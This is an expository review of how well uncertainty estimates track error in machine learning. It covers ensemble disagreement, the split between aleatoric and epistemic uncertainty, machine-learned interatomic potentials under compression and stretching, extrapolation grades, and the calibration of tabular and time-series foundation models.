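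Disagreement between models can also be a poor sign of error when outcomes are noisy. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions. Only one answer is right when the question is which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack (insulin), but several are reasonable when it is which drug to use for type 2 diabetes. If language models disagree about the hormone, their average prediction must give the right answer a low probability, so disagreement is a sign of error. Disagreement about the drug may be harmless. Suppose three models are each certain of a different drug, and the three drugs are equally likely answers. Mutual information, which measures the models' disagreement, is then as high as it can be, but their average prediction matches the true probabilities exactly.

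To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer frequencies, which they estimated from English Wikipedia. For a question about one essential component of the "fire triangle", they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives 35%, 36% and 29%. They then compared pairs of questions to see how often three language models disagreed more on the question with the larger error. Guessing would pick the right question 50% of the time. Disagreement picked it 85% to 87% of the time on trivia with single answers, but 50% to 51% and 58% to 60% of the time on two sets of questions with several valid answers.

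Wikipedia counts only approximate the true frequencies, although counts from other text collections were similar. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the error of the average prediction, but a defender of mutual information could reply that three models that are each certain of a different answer still lack knowledge, even if their average happens to be right. Either way, disagreement between models predicts error poorly when the outcome is noisy, as it is in most forecasts of future events.

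### What happens when images degrade

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), the classic study of uncertainty under changing data, compared the main methods of the time on data altered in steps, for example by adding blur or noise to images. Every method's calibration got worse as the changes grew, and rescaling a network's confidence using familiar data did not solve the problem. Ensembles performed best in most comparisons. The benchmark evaluated only total uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the epistemic part rises as it should.

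Ensembles do not always have the lead that Ovadia and colleagues found. Inoshita and Ueno trained five copies of a vision model on photographs of faces and then corrupted the test images. At the worst level of corruption, the accuracy of a single copy fell from 85% to 61%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy reached 27 percentage points. The gap was 17 points for the ensemble of all five, but 15 for a single copy with rescaled confidence, which needs a fifth of the computation. This result comes from one data set, so it does not overturn the earlier ranking.

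In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared twelve methods' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Images with a high aleatoric estimate usually had a high epistemic estimate too. The rank correlation between the two was at least 0.78 for every method, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. Some correlation is natural because ambiguous images are scarcer in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45.

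Correlation between the two estimates does not by itself show that the split has failed, because valid estimates have to be correlated, according to a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that Toure and Stephens cite. Detection results from Mucsányi and colleagues are stronger evidence against the split. They mixed ordinary images with corrupted ones and checked whether uncertainty was higher on the corrupted ones. The best ensemble-like method lost its advantage over an ordinary network when they used the standard formulas for the two parts instead of the method's best-performing score. The best performer overall was a specialised detector trained on corruption of exactly the strength used in the test, and it lost its lead when the corruption was one level stronger.

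### Evidence that the split can track unfamiliarity

Both parts also rose in the face experiment when images were corrupted, but each was slightly better than the other at measuring what it was meant to measure. Ten people had labelled each face, and their disagreement had a correlation of 0.66 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.59 with the epistemic one. For detecting corrupted images, the epistemic estimate scored 0.60 and the aleatoric one 0.59. This score is the chance that a corrupted image gets a higher estimate than a clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

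These margins are small but had some practical value. When Inoshita and Ueno set thresholds to reject 70% of the corrupted images, the epistemic estimate kept 18% of the familiar but ambiguous faces, compared with 10% for ordinary confidence. The epistemic estimate also more than doubled on images that contained no face, where its detection score was 0.75. On faces from another collection, its detection score was only 0.54, even though accuracy fell from 86% to 71%. Inoshita and Ueno see this weak response as desirable because the change in the images was mild, but a user would probably still want to know about a 15-point loss of accuracy.

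The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the method used to estimate it. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. They compared an ensemble of ten networks with a single network that had a normal distribution around its trained weights. Both became more uncertain on the polygons. Almost all of the increase was epistemic for the single network, but both kinds of uncertainty rose for the ensemble.

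Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, found a clearer separation for in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without retraining. Their method, which does not need an ensemble, has the model generate possible answers to an extra input similar to the one in question. It then adds each answer to the prompt and measures how uncertain the model still is about the original input. Knowing more answers would resolve uncertainty about the pattern but not uncertainty caused by noise. The remaining uncertainty is therefore an upper limit on the aleatoric part, and the reduction is a lower limit on the epistemic part.

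Suppose the members at 0.9 and 0.1 represent two equally plausible theories, and the extra input is the same question asked again. An imagined "yes" makes the 0.9 theory nine times as plausible as the other, which moves the average prediction from 0.5 to 0.82, and an imagined "no" moves it to 0.18. In both cases 0.68 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so at least 0.32 bits must be epistemic, and the true figure is 0.53. The limits are valid only if the language model updates its predictions roughly as probability theory requires. To bring the model closer to this, Jayasekera and colleagues averaged over different orderings of the examples and discarded extra inputs that shifted the original prediction too much.

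In one experiment, the prompt contained examples of a yes-or-no outcome whose probability changes smoothly with a single number. The researchers compared inputs of 0 and 5, which resembled the examples, with unfamiliar inputs of −15, −10, −5, 10 and 15. Epistemic uncertainty was highest at the unfamiliar inputs. As the researchers added examples, it fell at every input, but fastest at 0 and 5. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest at 0, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and stayed fairly stable at the unfamiliar inputs.

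The split is supposed to produce this pattern. However, the same simple rule generated the outcomes at every input, so the experiment does not show whether uncertainty would rise along with error if the relationship changed. Results on real questions were mixed. Jayasekera and colleagues took examples from one of three question sets and tried to detect questions from another. The epistemic part did better than total uncertainty in four of the six pairings, but its scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, and three of the six scores were worse than guessing.

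Detecting unfamiliar inputs may not be the right test of an epistemic uncertainty estimate. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) question the assumption that inputs far from the training data must have high epistemic uncertainty, because this uncertainty depends on which possibilities are plausible under the model. A model restricted to straight lines, with enough data to determine the line, should have no epistemic uncertainty at any distance from that data.

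### Doubt about whether the model applies

The physics taxonomy by Haußmann and colleagues deals with this by dividing epistemic uncertainty into four components, each with its own remedy:

| Source of doubt | What would reduce it |
|---|---|
| Repeated training on the same data gives different models | Better optimisation, or averaging over several runs |
| A different sample of data would have given a different model | More data |
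| No model of the chosen kind matches the true relationship | A wider range of models, or better assumptions |
| The model may not be valid in the new setting | Data or knowledge from the new setting |

More data from the original setting do not help with the last component. For the self-driving car that trained in San Francisco, another million miles on the same roads would make its predictions there more stable but would not provide information about snow in Boston. Haußmann and colleagues note that this component is usually impossible to observe, because it depends on the difference between the old relationship and the new one, which nobody has measured yet.

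An ensemble of identical networks with different random starting points directly measures only the first source of doubt. Training each member on a different sample of the data also measures part of the second. If no network of that kind can match the truth, or if the new setting follows different rules, the members may disagree, but they are not guaranteed to. What software reports as "epistemic uncertainty" therefore often covers less than people ordinarily mean by not knowing.

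### Why agreement is weak evidence

When a question has one right answer, strong disagreement among an ensemble's members is good evidence of a problem because they can't all be right. The ordinary networks that Shen and Meinshausen trained on air-quality data disagreed in this way, and researchers who simulate materials also use disagreement between models as a warning sign. Agreement is much less informative. Heiss and colleagues point out that networks trained on the same data are not statistically independent, even if each starts from different random weights.

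The fitted line is an extreme case because fitting it ten times to the same 11 points gives the same line each time. There is no disagreement between the fits, however far the line is from the true curve.

Each ensemble member's error has a shared part and an individual part, and disagreement between members reveals only the individual part. Suppose the shared part has a standard deviation of 3 and the individual part a standard deviation of 1. The members will scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 1, while the average is typically off by about 3. Adding members gives a better estimate of the scatter but does not reduce the shared error. Outside the training data, the shared error can grow quickly because the members learned from the same examples and extrapolate from them in the same way.

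The amount of disagreement also depends on choices that have little to do with knowledge. Heiss and colleagues list the learning rate, the batch size and whether each member sees all the data or a random resample. Developers usually make these choices without considering their effect on disagreement. In a synthetic example with training data between about −7 and 7, the members disagreed more outside that range, but not by enough to prevent overconfidence. Inoshita and Ueno first tried varying only the final layer of their face model, but the resulting epistemic estimates barely changed when the images were corrupted.

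Estimating uncertainty from a single language model's repeated answers has a similar weakness. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model that settles on one reading of an ambiguous question can answer it very consistently, so methods that rely on consistency give low uncertainty estimates.

Agreement between the models would be better evidence if they made different assumptions about the unseen region, because they would be less likely to make the same error. A straight line and a parabola can fit the 11 points about equally well, but at x = 100 their predictions usually differ by more than 100.

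## Experiments that stretch simulated materials beyond the training data

To find out how often models agree but are wrong as they extrapolate further from their training data, researchers need the true answers at many distances from that data. They rarely have these answers, except when they study simulated materials.

A machine-learned interatomic potential takes the positions and elements of a group of atoms and predicts their energy and the force on each atom. Researchers train it on results from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation that is accurate but slow. The trained potential is orders of magnitude faster, so it can drive simulations far too large for DFT. These simulations often reach atomic arrangements that are not in the training data, and checking them with DFT would take too long.

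Predictions for a small crystal take little computation to check. A researcher can stretch or compress the crystal by exactly 10%, predict its energy with the potential, and run DFT on the same arrangement of atoms. Repeating this in steps gives both the stated uncertainty and the actual error at each amount of stretching or compression. DFT also returns practically the same answer each time, so there is almost no aleatoric uncertainty. However, the error is measured only against DFT, and *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* (Simmons, Swinburne and colleagues, 2026) points out that different versions of DFT give different forces for the same atoms.

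### Carbon under compression and tension

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, ran this test on carbon. Their data were 4,788 arrangements of atoms in diamond, graphite, and single and double layers of graphene. Most came from simulations of atoms vibrating at between 300 and 900 kelvin, and some from graphene stretched or compressed by up to 3%. They trained small neural networks, with three hidden layers of 128 units each, on 90% of the data, and built four ensembles of 100 models:

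| Ensemble | How the 100 models differ |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Each trains on a different random resample of the data |
| Dropout | All come from one trained network, with a different random tenth or so of its units switched off |
| Random initialisation | Each starts its training from different random weights |
| Snapshot | All are saved copies of one network, taken every 100 passes through the data |

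The uncertainty was simply the standard deviation of the 100 predictions, with no recalibration.

On held-out arrangements like those in the training data, the average uncertainty was about the same size as the average error in three of the four ensembles. The bootstrap ensemble was often overconfident about forces, probably because many training arrangements were successive frames of the same simulation, so resampling them changed very little. In the other three, uncertainty correlated only weakly with the error of individual predictions, even on these held-out arrangements.

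The researchers then varied the spacing of each crystal by up to 10% in either direction. For graphene and graphite, the true energies near the normal spacing fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. Under strong compression or tension, the predictions became less accurate, and in many cases the uncertainty did not grow as fast as the error.

The diamond results were much worse. Most of the true energies were more than one standard deviation from the prediction, whereas a well-calibrated forecast with bell-shaped errors would miss by that much only about a third of the time. When the crystal was stretched, the predicted energy flattened out instead of rising. The models were extrapolating, even though 759 of the training arrangements were diamond. Kurniawan and colleagues mapped the surroundings of individual atoms and found that the perfect diamond crystals in the test barely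 overlapped with the vibrating ones in the training data.

Uncertainty rose modestly as the models left the training data, but more slowly than the error. Further out, it levelled off or even fell while the error kept growing. For graphene and graphite, this levelling off or decline appeared only when the researchers widened the range to 20%. Some version of this pattern occurred with all four ensembles and all three materials.

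Uncertainty that falls as the model moves away from its training data is a worse problem than uncertainty that rises too slowly. With a slow but steady rise, a larger value still means a greater distance, so a user could correct for it. Once uncertainty falls, the same low value can mean that the model is well inside its training data or far outside them, and multiplying every value by a constant would not distinguish the two cases. A correction that varies with the atoms' surroundings, such as the one Ho, Ortner and Wang (2026) fit in *Flexible uncertainty calibration for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, might do better, but it also has to be fitted to cases where the error is known.

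This evidence is unusually clean because the true energy is known at every distance, so noisy outcomes or a biased choice of cases cannot explain the pattern. It is also narrow, since the experiment covers one element, one data set and networks that are tiny by current standards. Kurniawan and colleagues do not present the result as a general rule.

### Why the models' disagreement shrinks

One possible cause is the function that the networks' units apply, the hyperbolic tangent, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Far from the training data, most units could be stuck near one of these limits. Each model's prediction would then stop changing with the input, so the disagreement between models would stop growing.

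Kurniawan and colleagues tested this explanation in graphene. When they compressed the lattice parameter, which sets the spacing of the atoms, to 2.3 ångströms, uncertainty was fairly high and the outputs of the last layer were spread out. At 2.0 ångströms, uncertainty was lower and the outputs had saturated, or piled up at their limits, as predicted. But the outputs were also saturated near the normal spacing, well inside the training data. Saturation is therefore not unique to extrapolation, and the researchers conclude that it cannot fully explain the fall in uncertainty. Saturation may still play some part, since uncertainty was low in both places where it occurred.

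They also repeated the experiment with SchNet, a graph neural network that learns its own description of each atom's surroundings. SchNet was also overconfident outside the training data, and in some cases its uncertainty levelled off. SchNet's standard design uses an activation function with no upper limit, which is another reason to doubt that saturation alone explains these results.

Forcing the models to differ more had mixed results. Kurniawan and colleagues raised the dropout rate, the share of units that the dropout ensemble switches off, from its usual 10%. For stretched diamond, the uncertainty increased and came closer to the error. For compressed diamond, neither the uncertainty nor the error changed much. At a rate of 80%, the networks could no longer learn the energy curve and predicted a nearly flat line with little disagreement. A developer would have to choose the rate without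 knowing the errors outside the training data, and there is no general rule for choosing it.

A newer experiment seems to contradict these results. In *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) trained three copies of a modern potential on 30,000 varied structures, then stretched and compressed crystals of six elements, including aluminium, iron and silicon. The spread between the copies' energy predictions grew at least tenfold under both compression and stretching for every element.

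However, the test counted a success if disagreement exceeded the tenfold threshold anywhere in the compressed or stretched range, so an ensemble whose disagreement peaked and then fell would still have passed. The two studies are therefore compatible. Disagreement can be a good sign that a model has reached the edge of its training data, even if it is a poor measure of how far beyond the edge the model has gone.

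### Errors that no parameter setting removes

A potential's uncertainty estimates can be too low even when it is fitted to plenty of data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) argue that the main source of error in many potentials is misspecification, meaning that the potential is too simple to match every DFT result. Developers keep potentials simple so that they run fast. With enough data, standard Bayesian fitting still gives almost no uncertainty for such a potential, much as happened with the straight line fitted to 1,100 measurements.

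Perez and colleagues use POPS (pointwise optimal parameter sets), a method introduced in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (2024). For each training result, POPS finds the parameter setting that reproduces that result exactly and fits the others as well as possible. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no single setting can match every result, these settings differ, and adding more data does not remove the differences. POPS then samples settings at random from the smallest box that encloses them all. Running a simulation with each sampled setting gives a range of predictions.

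The researchers tested this on tungsten, using a fairly simple potential trained on 129,853 energies and force components. They drew 500 settings from the resulting box. On held-out data, 2.1% of energies and 3.3% of force components fell outside the full range of the 500 predictions. The researchers also predicted properties that were not explicitly in the training data, such as the energies of 13 crystal structures and of defects where an extra atom is squeezed into the crystal. The range contained the DFT value in every case.

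The standard deviation of the predictions was a good guide to the error for some of these properties but not others. For the extra-atom defects, the average ratio of error to standard deviation was 0.99, close to the ideal of 1. For the energies of tungsten surfaces it was 0.24, so the stated uncertainty was about four times too large.

These were tests of new properties, not of increasing distance. The training data came from a procedure that makes atomic surroundings as varied as possible, so many of the defects may have been less unfamiliar than they sound. The bent curve x + 0.02x² from earlier sections shows what could happen further out. Suppose POPS fits a straight line to 11 noise-free points between x = 0 and x = 10. By construction, its range contains the truth at each of those points:

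| x | Range from POPS | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 to 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 23 to 25 | 28 |
| 100 | 114 to 125 | 300 |

POPS estimates the line's error only from its misfit within the training data, so it cannot detect that the line fits much worse outside that data.

Perez and colleagues also applied POPS to MACE-MPA-0, a large pretrained potential that covers most of the periodic table. They left the model unchanged and fitted a linear correction to its energies, using 256 internal features per atom. When they fitted the correction on half of a large materials database, only about 1% of the energies in the other half fell outside the predicted range. This is encouraging for large models, but the two halves came from the same database. The researchers also did not run an ensemble of MACE models for comparison. Their argument that ensembles overlook misspecification rests on theory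 and earlier studies.

Some of the settings that POPS draws describe impossible materials, such as a stable crystal that would fall apart at the slightest vibration. Simmons and colleagues therefore add physical requirements and discard settings that violate them. Laws of physics are more likely than most assumptions to hold beyond the training data.

### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

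An extrapolation grade measures how far an atom's surroundings are from those in the training data, without using the predicted energy. The established version, D-optimality, describes each atom's surroundings with a list of numbers, or features. If there are 100 features, an algorithm picks 100 training examples that are as different from each other as possible. It then writes any new example as a weighted sum of those 100. The grade is the largest weight, ignoring signs, and a grade above 1 counts as extrapolation.

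Suppose each atom is described by two features, and the chosen examples are (10, 0) and (0, 5). A new atom at (5, 2) is 0.5 times the first example plus 0.4 times the second, and its grade is the larger multiple, 0.5. An atom at (30, 2) is 3 times the first plus 0.4 times the second, so its grade is 3. Unlike disagreement between models, the grade keeps growing as long as the features do.

In *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared this grade with ensembles on tungsten. When the training data were ordinary crystals and simple defects, the grade flagged over 99% of a set of more complex defects. An ensemble of six models missed about 33% of them when judged by energies and 16% when judged by forces.

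They then made the task harder by training on a mixture of 30 slightly deformed crystals and 30 tiny spheres of tungsten in a vacuum. Every test arrangement was of a kind absent from the training data, yet the ensemble flagged only 0.076% of them, while the grade flagged 75.4%. The ensemble's disagreement still tracked the force errors well, so the problem was the alarm threshold. The spheres were hard to predict, and their high uncertainty during training set the threshold so high that almost nothing else could reach it. The researchers solve this by sorting the training data into clusters of similar arrangements and computing a separate grade within each.

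An atom flagged as unfamiliar does not necessarily have a large error. In the simpler of the two tungsten tests, many atoms with grades above 1 had very small errors. In *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys*, Shuang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking. An ensemble was a more reliable guide to error than D-optimality on alloys of up to 16 metals. The ranking depends partly on whether a test measures how well a method detects unfamiliar atoms or how well it predicts errors.

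The grade that Lysogorskiy and colleagues introduced in October 2026 is designed for large pretrained potentials, where training several copies is very expensive. It works in four steps:

1. It takes the features that the potential has already computed for an atom, over 7,000 numbers in one model. It scales them to a standard length and compresses them to 128, then adds a few numbers that record their original size.
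2. It finds the nearest cluster of training examples for the same element.
3. It measures the distance to the cluster's centre relative to the cluster's own spread in each direction. If the cluster has a spread of 0.1 in one direction and 2 in another, a step of 1 counts as 10 in the first direction and as 0.5 in the second.
4. It divides this distance by a threshold near the upper end of the cluster's training distances, so that a grade of 1 marks the edge of the training data.

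Between 2% and 5% of training atoms have grades above 1. The calculation needs only one model and adds at most about 6% to a simulation's running time.

The numbers that record size turned out to be essential. Lysogorskiy and colleagues compared several warning signals, both on the stretched and compressed crystals and on two large collections of DFT results. One collection resembled the training data and the other did not. The correlations below compare how each signal and the force error rank the atoms, after averaging each signal over neighbouring atoms:

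| Warning signal | Detects compression | Detects stretching | Correlation with error, similar data | Correlation with error, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of three models | Yes | Yes | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| New grade | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| New grade on unscaled features | Yes | No | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| D-optimality with clusters | Yes | Yes | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The grade on unscaled features had slightly better correlations than the version the researchers chose, but it failed the stretching test for all six elements. As atoms move out of each other's range, these features shrink towards zero, which lies in the middle of the training data, so a crystal that had been pulled apart looked ordinary. This failure showed up only in the controlled stretching, not in average performance on a large test set.

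The researchers also tested extrapolation in composition by training a potential on molybdenum alloys with up to 25% tungsten and testing it on alloys all the way to pure tungsten. They used a larger potential in place of DFT. The grade and the errors both rose towards the tungsten-rich end, which is the desired pattern, although the two metals are chemically similar.

In a large pretrained potential, the grade separated accurate predictions from very inaccurate ones. On the unfamiliar collection, the average force error was 0.12 electronvolts per ångström for atoms with grades up to 1 and 8.4 for the 29% with higher grades. When the developers added that collection to the training data, the share of atoms with grades above 1 fell to 3%. But error does not rise in proportion to the grade. At high grades the typical error levels off while the worst errors keep growing, so a grade of 50 does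 not mean ten times the error of a grade of 5. Lysogorskiy and colleagues say that turning grades into error estimates requires separate reference data from the intended use.

### A classifier that reads the model's internal features

In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) predicted whether a potential's output is reliable, which is a simpler question than how large its error is. Their method, PROBE, is a small neural network that takes the internal features of a trained potential as input, without changing the potential. They trained it on molecules with known errors to distinguish the better half of the potential's predictions from the worse half, divided at an error of 1.64 kilocalories per mole.

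The potential was AIMNet2, which predicts the energies of mostly organic molecules. On 3.76 million held-out molecules, disagreement among four AIMNet2 models had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the error. Classifying the half of the molecules with the most disagreement as unreliable was right 57.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for PROBE. PROBE was at least 90% confident for about a quarter of the molecules, and it was right on 93.2% of those.

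The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble. PROBE had trained on labelled errors, while nobody had tuned the ensemble to this task. The ensemble's rule also had to call half of the predictions unreliable, although about 60% of the held-out molecules were below the dividing line, so even a perfect ranking could not have scored above 90%. Still, the ensemble did worse than calling every prediction reliable, which would have been right about 60% of the time. The low correlation of 0.23 is stronger evidence against the ensemble, because it does not depend on where the threshold is.

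This figure is much lower than the 0.69 and 0.80 that three models achieved in the study by Lysogorskiy and colleagues. The two studies differ in the potential, the materials and the quantity predicted, so the gap could have several causes. One is that disagreement can at best indicate the typical size of an error, and an individual prediction can be close to the truth by luck. Heid, Schörghuber and colleagues (2024), in *Spatially Resolved Uncertainties for Machine Learning Potentials*, found that uncertainty correlates strongly with error when it is added up over groups of atoms, but not for single predictions. The range of test cases may also matter, because ranking is easier when a collection contains both easy and very unfamiliar cases than when most cases are similar.

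Held-out molecules are not necessarily far from the training data, so these results mostly concern familiar chemistry. PROBE did often flag molecules containing iodine, boron or selenium, which suggests that it responds to some gaps in the training data. But PROBE is also a trained model, so it has to extrapolate whenever the potential does. Mehdi and colleagues acknowledge that it performs worse on chemical surroundings that are completely absent from the training data. They leave it to future work to test this directly by training on molecules made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen and testing on ones that contain heavy halogens or transition metals.

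## Pretrained models for tables and time series

Most of the materials models learned from a single dataset, so they had no examples of how relationships behave beyond its range. A model trained on many different datasets could in principle learn how often relationships continue, bend or level off, and set its uncertainty accordingly. Developers now train models for tables and time series on very many datasets, and users apply them to new data without retraining.

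### Training on synthetic datasets

A prior-data fitted network is a neural network that takes a whole dataset as its input. One prominent example is TabPFN, a transformer (the design behind large language models) with about 7 million parameters. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain how its training works:

1. A program invents a rule for generating data. The rule is a random web of causes and effects, whose links are small neural networks or decision trees.
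2. The program uses the rule to generate the rows of a table, each with some features and an outcome.
3. It splits the rows into a context, which the network receives in full, and held-out queries, whose outcomes it hides.
4. The network outputs a predictive distribution for each query. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that it gives the true outcome a higher probability.

The developers generated about 130 million datasets in this way. A user supplies a real table as context, and the network returns a predictive distribution for a new row without updating its weights.

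The training penalty for each query is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, which is a proper scoring rule. Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, show that the average penalty splits into two parts:

$$\text{average penalty} = \text{constant} + \text{average distance from the Bayesian prediction}$$

The Bayesian prediction averages over all the synthetic rules, giving more weight to those that fit the context better. A perfectly trained network would therefore make predictions for every new table as if one of these rules had generated it.

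How cautious a pretrained model is outside the data depends on the synthetic worlds it was trained on. Suppose the rows it is given cover inputs from 0 to 1, and the outcome equals the input in all of them. In half of the synthetic worlds that fit these rows, the outcome keeps rising with the input, and in the other half it stays at 1 for all inputs above 1. At an input of 5, the best prediction is a 50% chance of 5 and a 50% chance of 1, with an average log loss of 0.69. Giving 90% to the rising version would raise the loss to 1.20. But if the outcome kept rising in 99% of the worlds, the best prediction from the same rows would be a 99% chance of 5, and the 95% interval would contain only 5. Neither prediction allows for a true value of 9, because none of the synthetic worlds that fit the rows produce it.

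TabPFN's training also includes few examples of distant extrapolation, because the held-out rows come from the same distribution as the context. With one feature and 31 rows of context, a held-out row falls outside the context's range only about 6% of the time (2 in 32), and usually not by much.

Zhang and colleagues found that TabPFN did much worse than ordinary linear regression when the outcome was a plain sum of 100 features, and that adding more rows did not help. They suspect that such tables are rare in TabPFN's synthetic training collection but could not check, because it is proprietary. A user can read a Gaussian process's assumptions from its kernel, but has no similar way to find out what TabPFN assumes about an unseen region.

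### TabPFN and a Gaussian process outside the training range

Zhang and colleagues tested extrapolation directly. They took 11 or 31 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcomes, and had both methods produce 95% intervals for inputs out to ±4.5. They repeated this 100 times for each of four functions. These are the averages outside the training range:

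| Function | Training points | TabPFN coverage | TabPFN interval length | Gaussian process coverage | Gaussian process interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, x | 11 | 92.8% | 5.1 | 56.0% | 2.4 |
| Straight line, x | 31 | 98.3% | 5.9 | 71.9% | 2.0 |
| Parabola, x² | 11 | 42.9% | 8.5 | 4.2% | 0.8 |
| Parabola, x² | 31 | 68.2% | 11.9 | 8.1% | 1.9 |
| Step from 0 to 1 | 11 | 100.0% | 3.4 | 94.3% | 2.3 |
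| Step from 0 to 1 | 31 | 99.8% | 3.8 | 99.8% | 2.4 |
| Zigzag | 11 | 100.0% | 2.5 | 29.8% | 0.4 |
| Zigzag | 31 | 99.9% | 5.0 | 53.3% | 0.9 |

TabPFN became less certain outside its training range. For the parabola with 31 points, its intervals averaged 0.4 units wide inside that range and 11.9 outside it. Its best guess stayed near the last observed level, which is correct for the step function but increasingly wrong for the line and the parabola. The intervals were wide enough to make up for this error on the line, but not on the parabola, which rises from 1 at the edge of the data to more than 20 at x = 4.5.

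The published figures don't show where the intervals stopped containing the truth. If the intervals contained it near the edge of the training data and missed it further out, 42.9% coverage would mean they began to miss at about x = 2.5, and 68.2% coverage would mean they began to miss at about x = 3.4.

More data from the same range made TabPFN's intervals outside that range wider for all four functions. The fitted line's intervals in earlier sections shrank with more data, even though its error stayed the same. TabPFN's intervals may have widened because extra points make it clearer how steeply a function is changing at the edge of the range.

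When the simple pattern does continue, TabPFN's intervals are wider than necessary. They averaged 5.9 units over the outer region. A straight line fitted to the same 31 points would give a 95% interval only about 0.7 units long at x = 4.5, which would be right if the relationship stayed linear.

The Gaussian process was a fairly weak baseline. It covered only 71% to 90% of outcomes even inside the training range, so extrapolation does not explain all of its failure. None of its candidate kernels had a linear term, so its uncertainty was also subject to the limit described earlier. TabPFN was less certain than a Gaussian process with common settings, but a better-chosen kernel could have changed the result for the line.

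Zhang and colleagues tested version 2 of TabPFN, and its developers have since released versions 2.5, 3 and 3.5. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared version 2.5 with Gaussian processes on six standard test functions and two real datasets. Neither method consistently had the better interval score.

On a function that describes buckling, with 40 training points and little noise, the Gaussian process scored 1.57 and TabPFN 0.66. The Gaussian process's intervals were far too narrow, so nearly all of its score came from the penalty for misses, while nearly all of TabPFN's came from the length of its intervals. The Griewank function, with ten inputs, happened to suit the Gaussian process's assumptions very well. With 100 training points, the Gaussian process scored 0.11 on it and TabPFN 2.46.

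With the smaller training sets, TabPFN's intervals were longer than the Gaussian process's on all six functions, which is consistent with TabPFN being the more cautious model. But Johnson and colleagues don't describe any test outside the training range, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the extrapolation result. They also note that TabPFN doesn't separate uncertainty caused by noise from uncertainty caused by lack of knowledge.

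A predictive distribution can also leave out some of the uncertainty that matters to a scientist. Shi and colleagues used TabPFN 2.6 to estimate the average effect of a particular mutation on a protein's stability. They drew 20 random contexts of 100 rows each from the same dataset of 8,754 mutations. The estimate was positive for six contexts and negative for 14. The spread of TabPFN's predictive distribution describes uncertainty about a single new measurement and does not directly show how much the estimated average would change with different rows.

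### Forecasts further into the future

In a time series, every forecast lies beyond the last observation. Time-series foundation models are neural networks trained on large collections of series from many fields, such as sales, traffic and electricity use. A typical model takes the recent history of a new series and outputs several percentiles of the predicted value for each of the next, say, 64 steps.

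Many of these models train on the quantile loss, a proper scoring rule for percentiles. For the 90th percentile, the loss penalizes an outcome above the forecast nine times as much as an outcome the same distance below it. The average penalty is lowest when 10% of outcomes exceed the forecast.

To forecast beyond one block, many models feed their own predictions back in as if they were observations. This can make intervals too narrow. Suppose that a series moves up or down at random at each step, with a standard deviation of 1. After n steps, its position has a standard deviation of √n. A model that adds its median forecast for the first 64 steps to the history treats that forecast as known, so its uncertainty starts again from zero:

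| Step | True standard deviation | Stated standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 95% |
| 65 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 19% |
| 128 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 83% |
| 256 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 67% |

The model in this example is perfectly calibrated within a single block, so all of the overconfidence comes from the feedback.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to carry the uncertainty forward. The "branching" method extends the history once with each of nine forecast percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, then runs the model on all nine versions and merges the results. This leaves out more extreme paths. The "trajectory" method takes more computation. It draws random values from the forecasts to build many possible futures, 100 in this study, and calculates percentiles from them.

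The study compared five pretrained models with two baselines: ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. The data were online reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rates, crime in New York and US patents. For each forecast percentile from the 10th to the 90th, the study compared the share of outcomes that should fall below it with the share that did.

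For forecasts of up to 64 steps, the average gap on every dataset except patents was 1 to 8 percentage points for the pretrained models and 6 to 20 for the baselines. The pretrained models were also not consistently overconfident or underconfident. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because developers train them on the quantile loss, whereas they train image and text models on other objectives.

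But the baselines were easy to beat because they were underconfident on those five datasets, and the pretrained models did better mainly by giving narrower intervals. ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been even on a synthetic series of pure random noise, where it should be almost perfect.

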